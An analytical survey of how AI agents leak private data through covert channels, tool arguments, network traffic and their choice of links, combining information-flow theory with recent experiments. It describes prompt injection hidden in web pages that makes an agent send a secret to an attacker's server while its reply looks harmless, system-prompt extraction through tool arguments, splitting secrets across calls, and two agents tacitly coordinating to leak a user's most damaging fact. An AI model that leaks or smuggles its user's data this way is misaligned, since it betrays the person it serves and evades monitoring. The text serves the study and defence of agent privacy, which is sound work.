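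Kemmerer's method requires a description of what each operation reads and changes, in English, formal notation or program code. It also assumes that only one process is active at a time, which rules out several agents working in parallel. An analyst could still draw up much of the table for an agent's tools. The columns would be the tools, and the rows whatever outsiders can observe, such as a website's request log, a shared calendar or the date on which a file last changed. But the analyst could not determine which data the model's choice of its next call depends on. A program's code shows this for the program's decisions, but no comparable description exists for a language model. The cautious choice is therefore to enter an R (read) for everything in the context. Every tool whose use leaves a visible trace then becomes a possible channel for every secret the agent has read, and the table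 no longer helps the analyst decide which channels to examine first.

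## Why a limit on leaked bits may not limit the harm

The ceilings above count every bit alike. Schroeder de Witt argued in June 2026 that cutting a channel down to a few bits does not ensure that little harm can pass through it when the sender can reason about what to send. He calls this the strategic confinement problem. He distinguishes an information-theoretic guarantee, which limits the bits a receiver can recover, from a harm-theoretic guarantee, which limits the worst damage the customer can suffer. Official guidance still focuses on the information-theoretic guarantee. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a copy of the US government's control on covert channel analysis, calls for a list of possible channels and an estimate of their maximum bandwidth.

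### How one bit can be enough

A customer who cannot work out the bill herself can only check that it looks plausible. She is still guaranteed that the owner can learn no more than the channel's capacity per bill multiplied by the number of bills. Suppose she has reduced this limit to a single bit.

What a leaked bit reveals depends on the program that sends it. According to Schroeder de Witt, nothing makes an ordinary program more likely to leak the most harmful part of a user's data than any other part. A program that reasons can search the data for the yes-or-no fact whose disclosure would hurt the user most, and use the bit to leak it.

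The receiver then has to know which question the bit answers. Naming one question out of a thousand would take about ten bits, which the channel doesn't have, but the sender may not need to name it. People who have to make matching choices without talking often settle on an option that stands out, which economists call a focal point or Schelling point. If both programs have enough information about the world to identify one fact in the record as far more important than the rest, each can pick that fact independently, and the channel only has to carry the answer.

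Suppose a tenant's assistant holds her credit record while it deals with a letting agency's agent about a flat. The record contains 2,000 bits of addresses, balances and payment dates. Publishing all of it would cost her $10,000, because landlords would refuse her and lenders would charge her more. Of that, $9,000 would come from the fact that she defaulted on a loan last year. If the harm were spread evenly over the record, each leaked bit would cost her $5. An assistant that leaked one bit at random would probably reveal something trivial, such as whether a house number is odd. But an assistant working for the agency would use that bit to reveal whether she had defaulted, which would cost her $9,000.

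By contrast, a single leaked bit of a 128-bit encryption key is of little use. It raises the chance of guessing the key on the first try from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷. Ten leaked bits leave 2¹¹⁸ possible keys, which would take about 10¹⁶ years to test at a trillion per second. It makes no difference which bits the sender chooses. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity reduction often works when harm is spread over many bits like this. But the total leaked across all runs has to stay small, because thirteen runs that each leak ten new bits would reveal the whole key.

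One leaked bit can also do damage by changing what two agents do together. If the assistant lets the agency know that the tenant must move within a week, the agency's agent can hold out for the full rent. Schroeder de Witt traces this part of the argument to Robert Aumann's 1974 work on correlated equilibrium, in which each player learns from a small signal which of many workable joint plans to follow.

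### Weighting information by its value

Researchers in quantitative information flow, the field that measures leakage in programs, had already stopped treating all bits alike. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, develop a measure called g-leakage, which four of them had introduced two years earlier. The analyst first writes down a gain function g(w, x), which is what the observer gains from guess w when the secret is really x. An observer who has seen nothing picks the guess with the highest average gain,

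G(X) = max Σ p(x) g(w, x),

where the sum runs over all secrets x and the maximum over all guesses w. After an observation Y the observer picks again, with updated probabilities, and G(X|Y) is the average result. The g-leakage is

log₂ [G(X|Y) / G(X)].

If the gain function gives value only to an exactly correct guess, the leakage it measures is min-entropy leakage, as in the case of the burglar with one attempt at the door. Other gain functions can also give value to a guess that is nearly right, or to a correct guess about one property of the secret.

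Alvim and colleagues give an example in which a program stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. An attacker who needs the whole list improves the chance of guessing it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless, while an attacker who needs only one password, no matter whose, goes from about one chance in a thousand to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits in each case. Alvim and colleagues therefore also define an additive measure of leakage, the chance after the leak minus the chance before, which is negligible for the first attacker and about 0.999 for the second.

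The theory also includes a result that looks like a reply to Schroeder de Witt. A channel's min-capacity, its largest possible min-entropy leakage, is an upper limit on its g-leakage for every gain function and every set of starting probabilities. An observer who can see only two different outcomes can therefore at most double the expected gain, just as they can at most double the chance of a correct guess. The limit holds for every channel with two outcomes, including whichever one a scheming sender would choose.

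How much comfort this gives depends on the starting point.

| Secret, all values equally likely | Chance of a correct guess before | After the most useful single bit |
|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| One of four diagnoses | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| One yes-or-no fact | 1 in 2 | Certain |

The doubling rule also assumes that no gain is negative, but in practice a wrong guess often causes a loss. Suppose an insurer saves $10,000 by turning away an applicant with a disease that 1 in 125 people have, and loses $200 in profit by turning away anyone else. Turning everyone away would lose $118 per applicant on average, so an insurer that can't tell who is sick accepts everyone and gains nothing. A reliable yes-or-no signal lets it refuse only the sick, which gains it $80 per applicant, or $800 if all the sums were ten times larger. The doubling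 rule would predict a gain of zero in both cases, because twice zero is zero.

If gains are unlimited, the largest possible difference may be infinite, so Alvim and colleagues restricted how far the payoffs of any one guess can spread. Limiting the loss in dollars therefore requires limiting the stakes as well as the leaked bits.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this literature but claims that its analysts specify in advance what the information is worth, while strategic agents can find out for themselves which fact does the most damage. I find that only partly convincing, since Alvim and colleagues also calculate the worst case over all gain functions, for analysts who don't know what the data may be worth later. Their example is someone's favourite dish, which is harmless to reveal until medical research links it to a disease. The strategic confinement argument mainly adds a warning about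 what a designer may conclude from a capacity figure.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proposes "maximal g-leakage", a leakage measure that includes several earlier ones as special cases. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) measures the leakage from a particular observation and proves that the average over all observations equals the ordinary value. Individual observations matter because, for example, one patient's result may reveal far more about that patient than the average result would.

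### Three ways back to a limit on harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked bits does limit harm if the sender is not strategic, if the two sides share too little knowledge to single out a harmful fact, or if the remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The last condition is hard to meet. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and an agent can leak 1 bit by choosing whether to make one visible call. Rarer facts have less entropy. For a disease that affects 1 person in 125, whether a given person has it carries about 0.07 bits.

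Even a channel below that level can do harm. Alvim and colleagues discuss a test that detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people, in a population where 1 person in 125 has cancer. The result carries about 0.02 bits of mutual information, roughly a third of the entropy of whether the person has cancer. Its min-entropy leakage is zero, because "no cancer" remains the best guess whatever the test shows. Yet a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to 9.4%, and an insurer or employer might well act on that. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt gives a stricter requirement, that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact, and this version is safer to use.

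Showing that the sender is not strategic is also not enough to limit the harm. The clinic assistant has no strategy when it opens the diabetes page, but it reveals the fact the user would most like to hide, because whoever built the directory gave each diagnosis its own page. In the database that Moskowitz and Kang studied, the sender is a Trojan horse, a program planted to leak data. It doesn't need to be able to reason, because its programmer can decide beforehand that it should leak the credit score. A designer therefore also has to show that nobody else has picked out the damaging fact. A reasoning agent can pick one out on the spot, from data that nobody prepared it for.

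### Whether two models would settle on the same fact

The most direct experimental evidence for this argument concerns shared knowledge. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on tasks that require matching choices without communication. One set of tasks used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to pick an answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to try to coordinate. The score was based on the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer.

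When told only to pick an option, models matched each other more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, often produced long arguments and then chose the first item in a shuffled list.

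Schroeder de Witt cites this study as support for his premise, and it makes the premise plausible. Models from the same family agreed more often than mixed groups, so the risk may be greater when both agents are built on the same model. The failures on cultural questions count against the premise, since culture partly determines which personal facts are shameful or damaging, though a loan default is a fairly obvious case. The main analysis used open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are much weaker than the models behind the best agents in late 2026. None of the tasks required one player to learn a secret that the other knew.

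Even once the question is settled, the receiver has to notice that a signal exists and know which signal means yes. If the tenant's assistant conveys the default by asking for a morning viewing, the agency's agent must not read the request as good news. A receiver who is equally likely to read the signal either way learns nothing. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a receiver who reads the signal correctly nine times in ten receives about 0.53 bits. Parties who deal with each other repeatedly could learn a convention, and Schroeder de Witt notes that training can produce conventions that an outsider cannot predict or reproduce. The claim that one bit is enough is least certain for strangers who meet only once.

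The argument also depends on the sender being willing to harm its own user, which Schroeder de Witt did not test. He claims only that the classical bounds don't support a conclusion about harm by themselves. He does not dispute the bounds, which hold whether or not the sender is strategic. No one seems to have published a reply to his note yet.

### Setting limits fact by fact

Schroeder de Witt suggests that efficient remedies may depend on shaping agents' incentives and common knowledge, rather than on better monitoring or smaller channels. He admits that it is far from clear which tools could control common knowledge. He also expects the problem to get worse as agents become more capable, because better monitoring mostly helps measure and reduce channel capacity, while the agents get better at using the capacity that remains. Experiments by Aharon and colleagues only partly fit that expectation,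 since larger models coordinated better but longer reasoning did not reliably help.

A more modest step is to set a separate limit for each fact that could do serious damage. The small message criterion of Moskowitz and Kang already covers how long a harmful message is, how fast it may arrive and how accurately. For a default or a diagnosis, the length is one bit, so the designer can only vary speed and accuracy. Delay helps little, because a diagnosis is usually as damaging next month as it is today. The designer therefore has to reduce accuracy by making whatever the observer sees almost equally likely whether the answer is yes or no, which is close to requiring noninterference for that one fact. An agent could meet this requirement for a handful of facts and still leak many bits about matters that the user doesn't mind revealing.

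## Experiments on secrets in tool arguments

In the clinic and tenant examples, a single well-chosen bit was enough to cause harm. An agent that fills in a tool's arguments can usually send much more. A text argument of 64 characters can hold up to 384 bits, enough for the user's name, the diagnosis and the loan default in plain words.

### Fields that invite an answer

Before a model calls a tool, it reads a description of what the tool does and which fields a call must or may contain. A hotel-booking tool might require a city and a date, and allow optional notes. Software can check that the date is a date, but almost anything the model writes in the notes field is valid. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites a count by Shayesteh and Wilson of 2,344 tool specifications written for OpenAI's custom GPTs, of which 36.9% had at least one loosely constrained text field. The company that receives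 the arguments often writes the description too, which gives it some influence over what the agent sends.

Tool arguments are easier to check in one respect, because each value sits in its own typed field. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, classes them as structured for this reason. But the record of a call doesn't name the recipient of each value, which matters because a hotel may need a phone number that a weather service does not.

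An agent can reveal a secret in tool arguments without quoting it, by rewording it, encoding it, dividing it among several calls or writing something that only implies it. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's full name and street address, although the service needs only the city. The service can then guess a diagnosis that the agent never stated.

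The form a secret takes in the arguments affects measurement, because the easiest test is to search for the exact secret. To check how much such a search misses, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, judged by hand whether each of 200 outputs from their experiments gave away private content. In 88 outputs, the search had found the secret and the content was complete. Another 12 had no exact match but revealed something useful to an attacker, and the remaining 100 revealed nothing. Exact matching therefore missed 12 of the 100 leaks. The sample mixed several kinds of agent output, so the share missed in tool arguments alone could be higher or lower.

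Implied secrets are harder to count because people disagree about what a phrase reveals. Li and Xu labelled 35 calls themselves, then had GPT-4o and Claude label the same calls. On average, Li and Xu labelled 3.4 items as sensitive, GPT-4o 5.3 and Claude 7.6. The percentage of calls counted as leaks therefore depends partly on who labels them.

### What could leak and what did

Huang and colleagues designed their study to compare the places where an outsider might see private data. In their model, an agent selects some private records, puts them into its context, acts on them, and produces something an outsider can see. For each request, they note which records the agent selected and which of those an outsider could recover. An agent may use a record without showing any trace of it, so an outsider may be unable to recover any of the selected records.

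The researchers built four test agents. Two used a memory of 200 past records, one to answer questions about medical data and the other to act on the web. The third answered questions from a small store of documents. The fourth called a tool, and the researchers tested it twice, once with the outsider reading the arguments and once with the outsider reading the tool's result as the agent repeated it. The attacker is the person typing the requests, who tries to make the agent reveal records it should keep private. Each agent received thirty hostile requests in each of five repetitions, with five different models.

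With every model, both memory agents revealed everything they had retrieved, every time. The document agent revealed something on 80% to 98% of requests but everything on 21% at most. The tool agent varied much more from model to model:

| Model | Arguments: at least one record | Arguments: all retrieved records | Repeated result: at least one record | Arguments, with neutral requests: at least one record |
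|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28% | 26% | 37% | 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 27% | 27% | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 31% | 31% | 40% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 49% | 100% | 0% |

The last column comes from a control in which Huang and colleagues kept the task but removed the wording that asked for private content. GPT-4o went from revealing a record on almost every request to revealing none. Adding a defensive instruction while the attack continued had a weaker effect, lowering GPT-4o's rate for arguments from 99% to 46% and MiniMax-M2.7's from 27% to 19%.

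The researchers also ran a deterministic version of the tool agent, which removes the model's unpredictability. This showed that an outsider can in principle recover the records both from arguments and from repeated results. The table shows how much the models actually leaked, which ranged from nothing to nearly everything through the same field. A system's designer therefore cannot infer from a low measured rate that the field can carry little information, because another model or another wording may leak far more through it.

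The deterministic result that Huang and colleagues call an upper bound applies only to their test. The tool agent had five records and retrieved two at a time, so the experiment could not have registered more than that, however much an argument can hold.

Attackers can extract more than the measured rates under attack suggest. On the document agent, the study's main requests never got GPT-4o to reveal everything it had retrieved, but a cruder request for the whole contents succeeded 92% of the time. Leaks can also accumulate over repeated requests. MiniMax-M2.5 leaked through arguments on only 28% of requests, yet across thirty requests an outsider recovered an average of 4.2 of the five records.

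I give the Qwen figures little weight because Qwen's rate for repeated results is 40% in the main results but 100% in a robustness check on the same setting.

### Measuring what leaves the network

*Silent Egress*, a study by eBay researchers, measured leakage from network traffic. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and the user always asked it to summarise a web page. The software fetched the page and placed its text in the context, where the researchers had also put a secret. The page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to the researchers' server, which logged every request.

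The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page. They also varied whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They tested each of the sixteen combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The server received a request in 423 runs (88.1%). In 95% of those successful attacks, the reply to the user looked harmless.

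*AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, also found that checking only the final output would have missed 41.7% of privacy violations across 4,979 recorded runs. The missed violations occurred in messages between agents and in shared memory, so the figure can't be applied to tool arguments.

Dividing the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. When the instructions asked for the whole secret, the server received a request in 238 of 240 runs, and the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 97% of runs. When they asked for it in pieces, the server received a request in 185 of 240 runs, and the first contained such data in only 26%. The paper doesn't report how often all four pieces arrived, which an attacker would need to know. It also reports a lower rate for the first three requests together than for the first alone, which is impossible by its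 definition, so I leave that figure out.

A success rate like this gives only a lower limit on capacity, because the experiment didn't test whether the agent could send more. Suppose the secret is a random 128-bit key, and the agent delivers it whole in 97% of runs and sends nothing in the rest. The observer then gains about 124 bits per run on average.

The researchers also ran the agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted their server. This is good evidence that the hidden instructions caused the requests. But it reveals little about ordinary oversharing, because an agent that has never seen a server's address has no reason to contact it. An agent that sent too much to a legitimate weather service would also have passed this test.

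The researchers acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal, and they used one small model. They argue that larger models may be easier to exploit because such models follow instructions better and use tools more reliably. That is possible, but developers also train newer models to resist planted instructions, and this experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

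### Coding agents and their hidden instructions

In an earlier study, *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial agents that write and run software: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. The secret was the system prompt, the hidden text with which a vendor tells the model how to behave. Models often refuse to repeat this text when a user asks for it in conversation, but Xie and colleagues found that many would copy it into an argument when an outside tool listed it as an input. They suggest that a model treats filling in a field as routine work, and that its training to refuse has less effect there.

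The first tests used six simulated agents built from previously leaked system prompts, so the recovered text could be compared with a known reference. Average similarity to the reference ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the agents, where 1 is a perfect match. No conversational attack reached 0.70 on any agent.

The next tests used real products, in 25 combinations of agent and model. Tool arguments gave the most complete disclosure of the prompt in 18 combinations. In five others, four of them with GPT-5, no method extracted anything. In the remaining two, both with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking in conversation worked better than going through a tool. The same model could also behave differently in different products. GPT-5 disclosed the prompt in Cline but not in Cursor, Copilot, Windsurf or Trae.

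These results show that the route exists in real products, but they are not leakage rates. Xie and colleagues kept the best of ten attempts for each method. They had no authentic prompts to check against, so they scored each method by its share of the sentences that any method had recovered. A score of 1.00 means that the other methods found nothing extra, but the true prompt may have been longer. The secret also belonged to the vendor, not the user. Every copy of a product has the same hidden instructions, so an attacker can take his time extracting them on his own machine.

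The tested versions date from 2025, and the products have since changed. In a 2026 revision, Xie and colleagues report that Cursor and Claude Code no longer put full tool descriptions into the model's instructions and at first show the model only the tools' names. They also found that newer Claude models refuse planted instructions more often, based on a second attack in which a malicious tool tries to make the agent run a command. With the newer models, the attack's success rate fell from 60–70% to zero on Claude Code and from 40–100% to at most 30% on Cursor. The attack still succeeded every time on new versions of Cline, Windsurf and Trae with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers could not retest Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions.

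They did not repeat the disclosure test on the new versions. Hiding a tool's description makes the agent less likely to call the tool when nobody asked it to. In the disclosure test, however, the user deliberately had the agent use the tool, and the model must learn what the fields are before it can fill them in. The change may therefore protect less against disclosure than against the second attack.

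### Ordinary requests with no attacker

The three studies above all involve someone trying to extract a secret, but disclosure also happens when a user makes an ordinary request and the tool is honest. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026) described such disclosure by a prototype home agent in *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, a short talk at PEPR, the USENIX privacy engineering conference. If a user asks about the weather at their doctor's office, the agent can send the office's exact coordinates to an outside company, even though users may expect privacy from an agent that runs on their own device. The speakers report that in preliminary tests, most of the prototype's tool calls disclosed personal or sensitive details in the request itself. The published abstract doesn't say how many calls they examined or how they decided what was sensitive, so this result can't yet serve as an estimate of how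 often such disclosure happens.

Li and Xu ran a small controlled test of the same problem. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as asking a manager for a day off, and marked in advance which details the tool needed. They then gave the requests to three models, with and without an instruction to minimise private data. Without that instruction, 81% to 88% of tool calls included at least one unnecessary sensitive detail, though the models sent only 35% to 41% of the unnecessary details available to them. In the request for a day off, all three models included the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks in the email to the manager.

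The privacy instruction helped some models much more than others.

| Model | Calls with an unneeded sensitive detail | With a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

With only 20 requests per condition, the differences between models in the first column mean little, and the models are now old. Fu and Fu tested four models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. They wrote 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, and labelled each private value as one the agent could send freely, should ask about first, or should withhold. On the standard tasks, unprotected agents sent 81% or 84% of the values they should have asked about or withheld without asking, depending on which of the paper's averages is used. The agents completed almost all the tasks.

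Part of that rate comes from agents sending data without asking the user first. The benchmark counts a violation when an agent takes a phone number from a stored profile and sends it to a hotel without checking, even though the hotel may well need the number and many users would agree to send it. A user who regards the stored profile as permission would count fewer violations in the same calls.

An instruction to protect privacy reduced silent disclosure on the standard tasks to between 0% and 7%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 93–100% to 55–87%, because the agents also withheld details that the tools needed. This is why Fu and Fu, like Li and Xu, propose a filter that checks each argument before it is sent. The two studies count different things, so the lower rates in the newer one don't show that models have become better at following privacy instructions.

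Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap between these high rates and the near-zero leakage that Huang and colleagues found once they removed the hostile wording. Huang and colleagues looked for records that an ordinary answer had little reason to repeat. In the two privacy studies, the sensitive detail was part of the request or close to something the tool needed, and the agent had to judge how much of it to pass on. An agent can reliably keep unrelated records out of its tool arguments and still send a hospital's name when the tool needs only the city.

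How often agents disclose private data this way in daily use is unknown. Li and Xu chose requests that contained personal data, and they say the near-total exposure rate in their larger benchmark reflects a selection of privacy-critical cases and would be lower in general use. Fu and Fu used more realistic tools, taking the definitions from 26 real servers, including those of Shopify and GitHub, and recorded the arguments the tools received. Unprotected agents improperly disclosed at least one value in 92% of those tasks, but the researchers had written the scenarios to contain private data. Estimating the rate in daily use would require a sample of what people actually ask their agents to do, including the many requests that involve nothing private.

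## Experiments on an agent's choices, their order and their timing

An agent that types nothing private still decides which sites to open, in what order and when. Some researchers have watched agents at ordinary work and tried to infer the task or the user from the traffic. Others have built websites where the options a visitor chooses reveal what the researchers want to know. These sites reveal more per click, but the experimenter has to get the agent to visit them.

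### Watching which sites an agent visits

Even when a research agent runs on its user's own computer, the user's internet provider can often see the names of the websites it contacts, though encryption hides the pages. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, tested what such an observer could learn. Their agents visited about 70 to 140 domains per question, many more than a person would. The observer showed a language model five earlier lists of domains, each with the question that produced it, and asked it to guess the question behind a new list.

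With GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, the guesses scored 0.77 for matching the purpose of the original question and 0.735 for matching the kind of service it called for. Jeong and colleagues describe this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. The figures are average similarity scores that GPT-4 assigned, not the share of questions the observer recovered. In one example of what should count as a success, the original question compares Italy's and Spain's visas for digital nomads, and the guess asks how work visas differ across southern Europe. The guesses scored only 0.52 for matching the specific things a question was about.

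When the observer saw only 2% of the domains, which is one or two sites, the scores for purpose and service were 0.35 and 0.41, though even a poor guess earns some points on this scale. The score for purpose rose to 0.61 with 10% of the domains and to 0.765 with 40%, about as high as with all of them. An observer therefore gains most from the first few dozen sites. Adding the time of each visit brought no consistent improvement. Each dataset had only 20 test questions, so small differences between these scores mean little.

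Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer personal traits from a simulated week of browsing. They used synthetic users with 32 recorded traits each, and wrote some of the traits into the users' questions. The observer typically inferred 6 to 10 traits with a similarity score above 0.7 after three sessions, and 12 to 14 after seven, with 19 in the best case. The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98) and military veteran status (0.90). High scores on such traits are weak evidence of a leak, because an observer who assumed that every American has insurance and nobody is a veteran would also be right most of the time.

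### Watching encrypted traffic

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied the encrypted connection between a user and a cloud-based agent. An observer using only the number, size and timing of packets could tell five kinds of activity apart with 94.1% accuracy. Generating an image, for example, produces some text, then a wait, then a large burst of data. The observer could also tell which of 50 specialised agents a person was using, with an F1 of 0.866. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the true information that an observer recovered with the share of its recovered information that is true.

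An observer can get a hint of someone's job from the agents they use. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and gave the observer three guesses. Random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time if the groups were equally likely. The observer's guesses included it for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the observer used their agent preferences and succeeded 69.1% of the time. The training traffic came from prompts designed to bring out each agent's main function, so casual use may be harder to recognise.

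An agent's individual steps are harder to recognise. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of agents, matched the traffic to the agents' own logs, and sorted the steps into 47 groups, such as searching the web or writing code. Eight classifiers named the right group for 36% to 46% of steps, but always answering "search" would have been right for 25% of the test steps. Classifiers did better at assigning whole runs to one of five broad scenarios, with accuracy ranging from 43% to 73%.

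Li and colleagues also used the logs to check how much information the order of steps adds. Tasks from the same scenario were about 15% closer to each other in the kinds of steps they used than tasks from different scenarios were. They were about 6% closer in the order of those steps, and shuffling the steps removed most of that difference. Order therefore carries some information of its own, but less than the choice of steps does.

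Order and timing can reveal more when tasks have very different rhythms. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, fixing software bugs and clinical reasoning. They removed every measure of packet size and data volume, leaving only timing, pauses and the pattern of exchanges. From these they identified the kind of task 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With sizes included, they were right about 86% of the time.

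These fingerprints depend on how the team is organised. Some teams worked through a central planner, and in others every agent could contact every other. A classifier trained on one arrangement was right 83% of the time when tested on the same arrangement, but only 52% when tested on the other. All the agents ran the same small model on a local server, so the traffic had less irrelevant variation than it would have on a real network with several models.

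### When the menu of tools reveals little

An observer who can identify a task may still learn little about the person who asked for it. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 agent runs for 1,000 synthetic users, with tools from 25 real servers. They asked a language model to infer 17 attributes of each user, such as citizenship and religion, from the record of tool calls.

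| What the model could see | Attributes it got right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 17.97% |
| Tool names, descriptions and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus arguments | 27.71% |
| The same, plus results but no arguments | 24.54% |
| The complete record | 26.25% |

Given only the names and order of tool calls, the model did slightly worse than blind guessing. This is the clearest evidence that names and order alone can reveal very little about a user. It doesn't prove that they contain no information, since another attacker might make better use of them.

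The tools' names matter more to an observer who wants to know the purpose of a single request. In *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool provider tried to guess what the user had asked for. Removing any one of the tools' names and descriptions, their arguments, or their results made the guesses match the user's intent 14% to 22% less well. One of the tools recommends food for a healthy heart, so an agent reveals something about its user just by calling it. Calling a general calendar or map tool reveals much less. A choice reveals more when the available options correspond closely to private facts, and whoever runs a website can decide which options it offers.

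### Six signals compared

In the attack that Liang and colleagues studied, the website's options are written for this purpose. Before testing the whole attack, they compared six signals that an agent's requests could carry. All six tests used the same research question of why influenza can be more severe or deadly than COVID-19 among children. While an agent worked on one part of the question, the site offered it four references, one of which matched what the agent was looking for. The site then tried to identify the match from the agent's requests. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

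| Signal | Theoretical maximum, in bits | Trials that produced a signal | Right answers among those trials | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: whether the agent makes a request | 1 | 95.8% | 89.6% | 12.6 |
| Choice: which of k links it opens | log₂ k | 98.7% | 93.8% | 6.4 |
| Count: how many requests it makes, up to k possible counts | log₂ k | 90.2% | 73.5% | 15.8 |
| Order: the sequence in which it opens m pages | log₂ m! | 94.1% | 67.9% | 14.2 |
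| Timing: which of b periods a request falls in | log₂ b | 87.3% | 58.6% | 26.5 |
| Size: which of b ranges the amount of data falls in | log₂ b | 41.5% | 62.4% | 9.3 |

A choice among four links can carry 2 bits. Presence can carry only 1 bit at a time, so the site needed two rounds to identify one of four references. Size often failed to produce a signal because it works only if the agent can fetch part of a file.

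The agent's choice of link was the most accurate and fastest signal. It also depends least on whether the agent obeys the page, since the agent opens the link it finds most useful. An agent's timing might reveal less in ordinary work than in this test, because nobody has arranged for it to encode anything. But it might reveal more over a long run, as it did in the experiments on teams of agents.

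The table gives a clear ranking but not precise rates. The experiment used only one question, so it doesn't show how much the rates would change with the subject, and the paper gives no margins of error.

### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy can be converted into a minimum amount of leaked information with Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose the four references are equally likely to be the one the agent wants. The secret then holds 2 bits. Once the site has made its guess, two things may still be uncertain: whether the guess is right, and if it is wrong, which of the other three references is the right one. If e is the probability of a wrong guess, the first uncertainty is

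h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

The second matters only when the guess is wrong, and it can be at most log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. With k options instead of four, the remaining uncertainty about the secret X after an observation Y is therefore at most

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂ (k − 1).

For choice, e is 0.062. The first term is 0.335 bits and the second is 0.062 × 1.585 = 0.098 bits. They add up to 0.43 bits, so at least 1.57 of the 2 bits leaked. For timing, e is 0.414 and the two terms are 0.979 and 0.656 bits, so at least 0.37 bits leaked. Timing more than doubled the site's chance of a right answer, but this guaranteed minimum is less than a fifth of the 2 bits. The same method gives minimums of 1.35 bits for presence, 0.75 for count, 0.59 for order and 0.45 for size.

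Multiplying 2 bits by 93.8% gives 1.88 bits, which is too high because the site, like the receiver on Shannon's noisy line, cannot identify which of its answers are wrong.

These figures cover only trials that produced a signal. If the four references are equally likely whether or not a signal appears, so that a missing signal reveals nothing, the minimum per trial is the figure above multiplied by the share of trials with a signal. Choice barely changes, at 1.55 bits. Timing drops to 0.32 bits and size to 0.19, so size falls behind timing even though it was more accurate when it produced a signal. The adjustment suits presence less well, because a missing request is part of that signal.

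Dividing the minimum leak per trial by the time per attempt gives a minimum rate, which can be compared with the audit threshold in the 1985 US standard, 1 bit every 10 seconds. Choice leaked at least 1 bit about every 4 seconds, and the minimum rate for presence was just above the threshold. The minimum rates for the other signals were below it, including timing at 1 bit every 83 seconds. The true rates may all be higher.

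A minimum calculated from one classifier's accuracy can understate how much an observer could learn. Pouryousef and colleagues directly estimated how much a stream of traffic reveals about which of ten language models produced it, a secret of 3.32 bits. They estimated that the sizes of bursts of data leaked 3.02 bits. A classifier that used the same features was right 86.9% of the time, which implies a leak of at least 2.34 bits by Fano's inequality. The direct estimate may be too high because it treats different features of the traffic as independent.

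### More options and finer distinctions

Whether offering more links increases the leak depends on the observer's aim. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 93.8% with four links to 50% with sixteen. Fano's inequality guarantees only 1.05 of the 4 bits with sixteen links, less than the 1.57 bits it guarantees with four. But sixteen links are better for an observer who needs a single correct guess, because they raise the chance of being right from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2, a factor of eight, while four links raise it by a factor of less than four.

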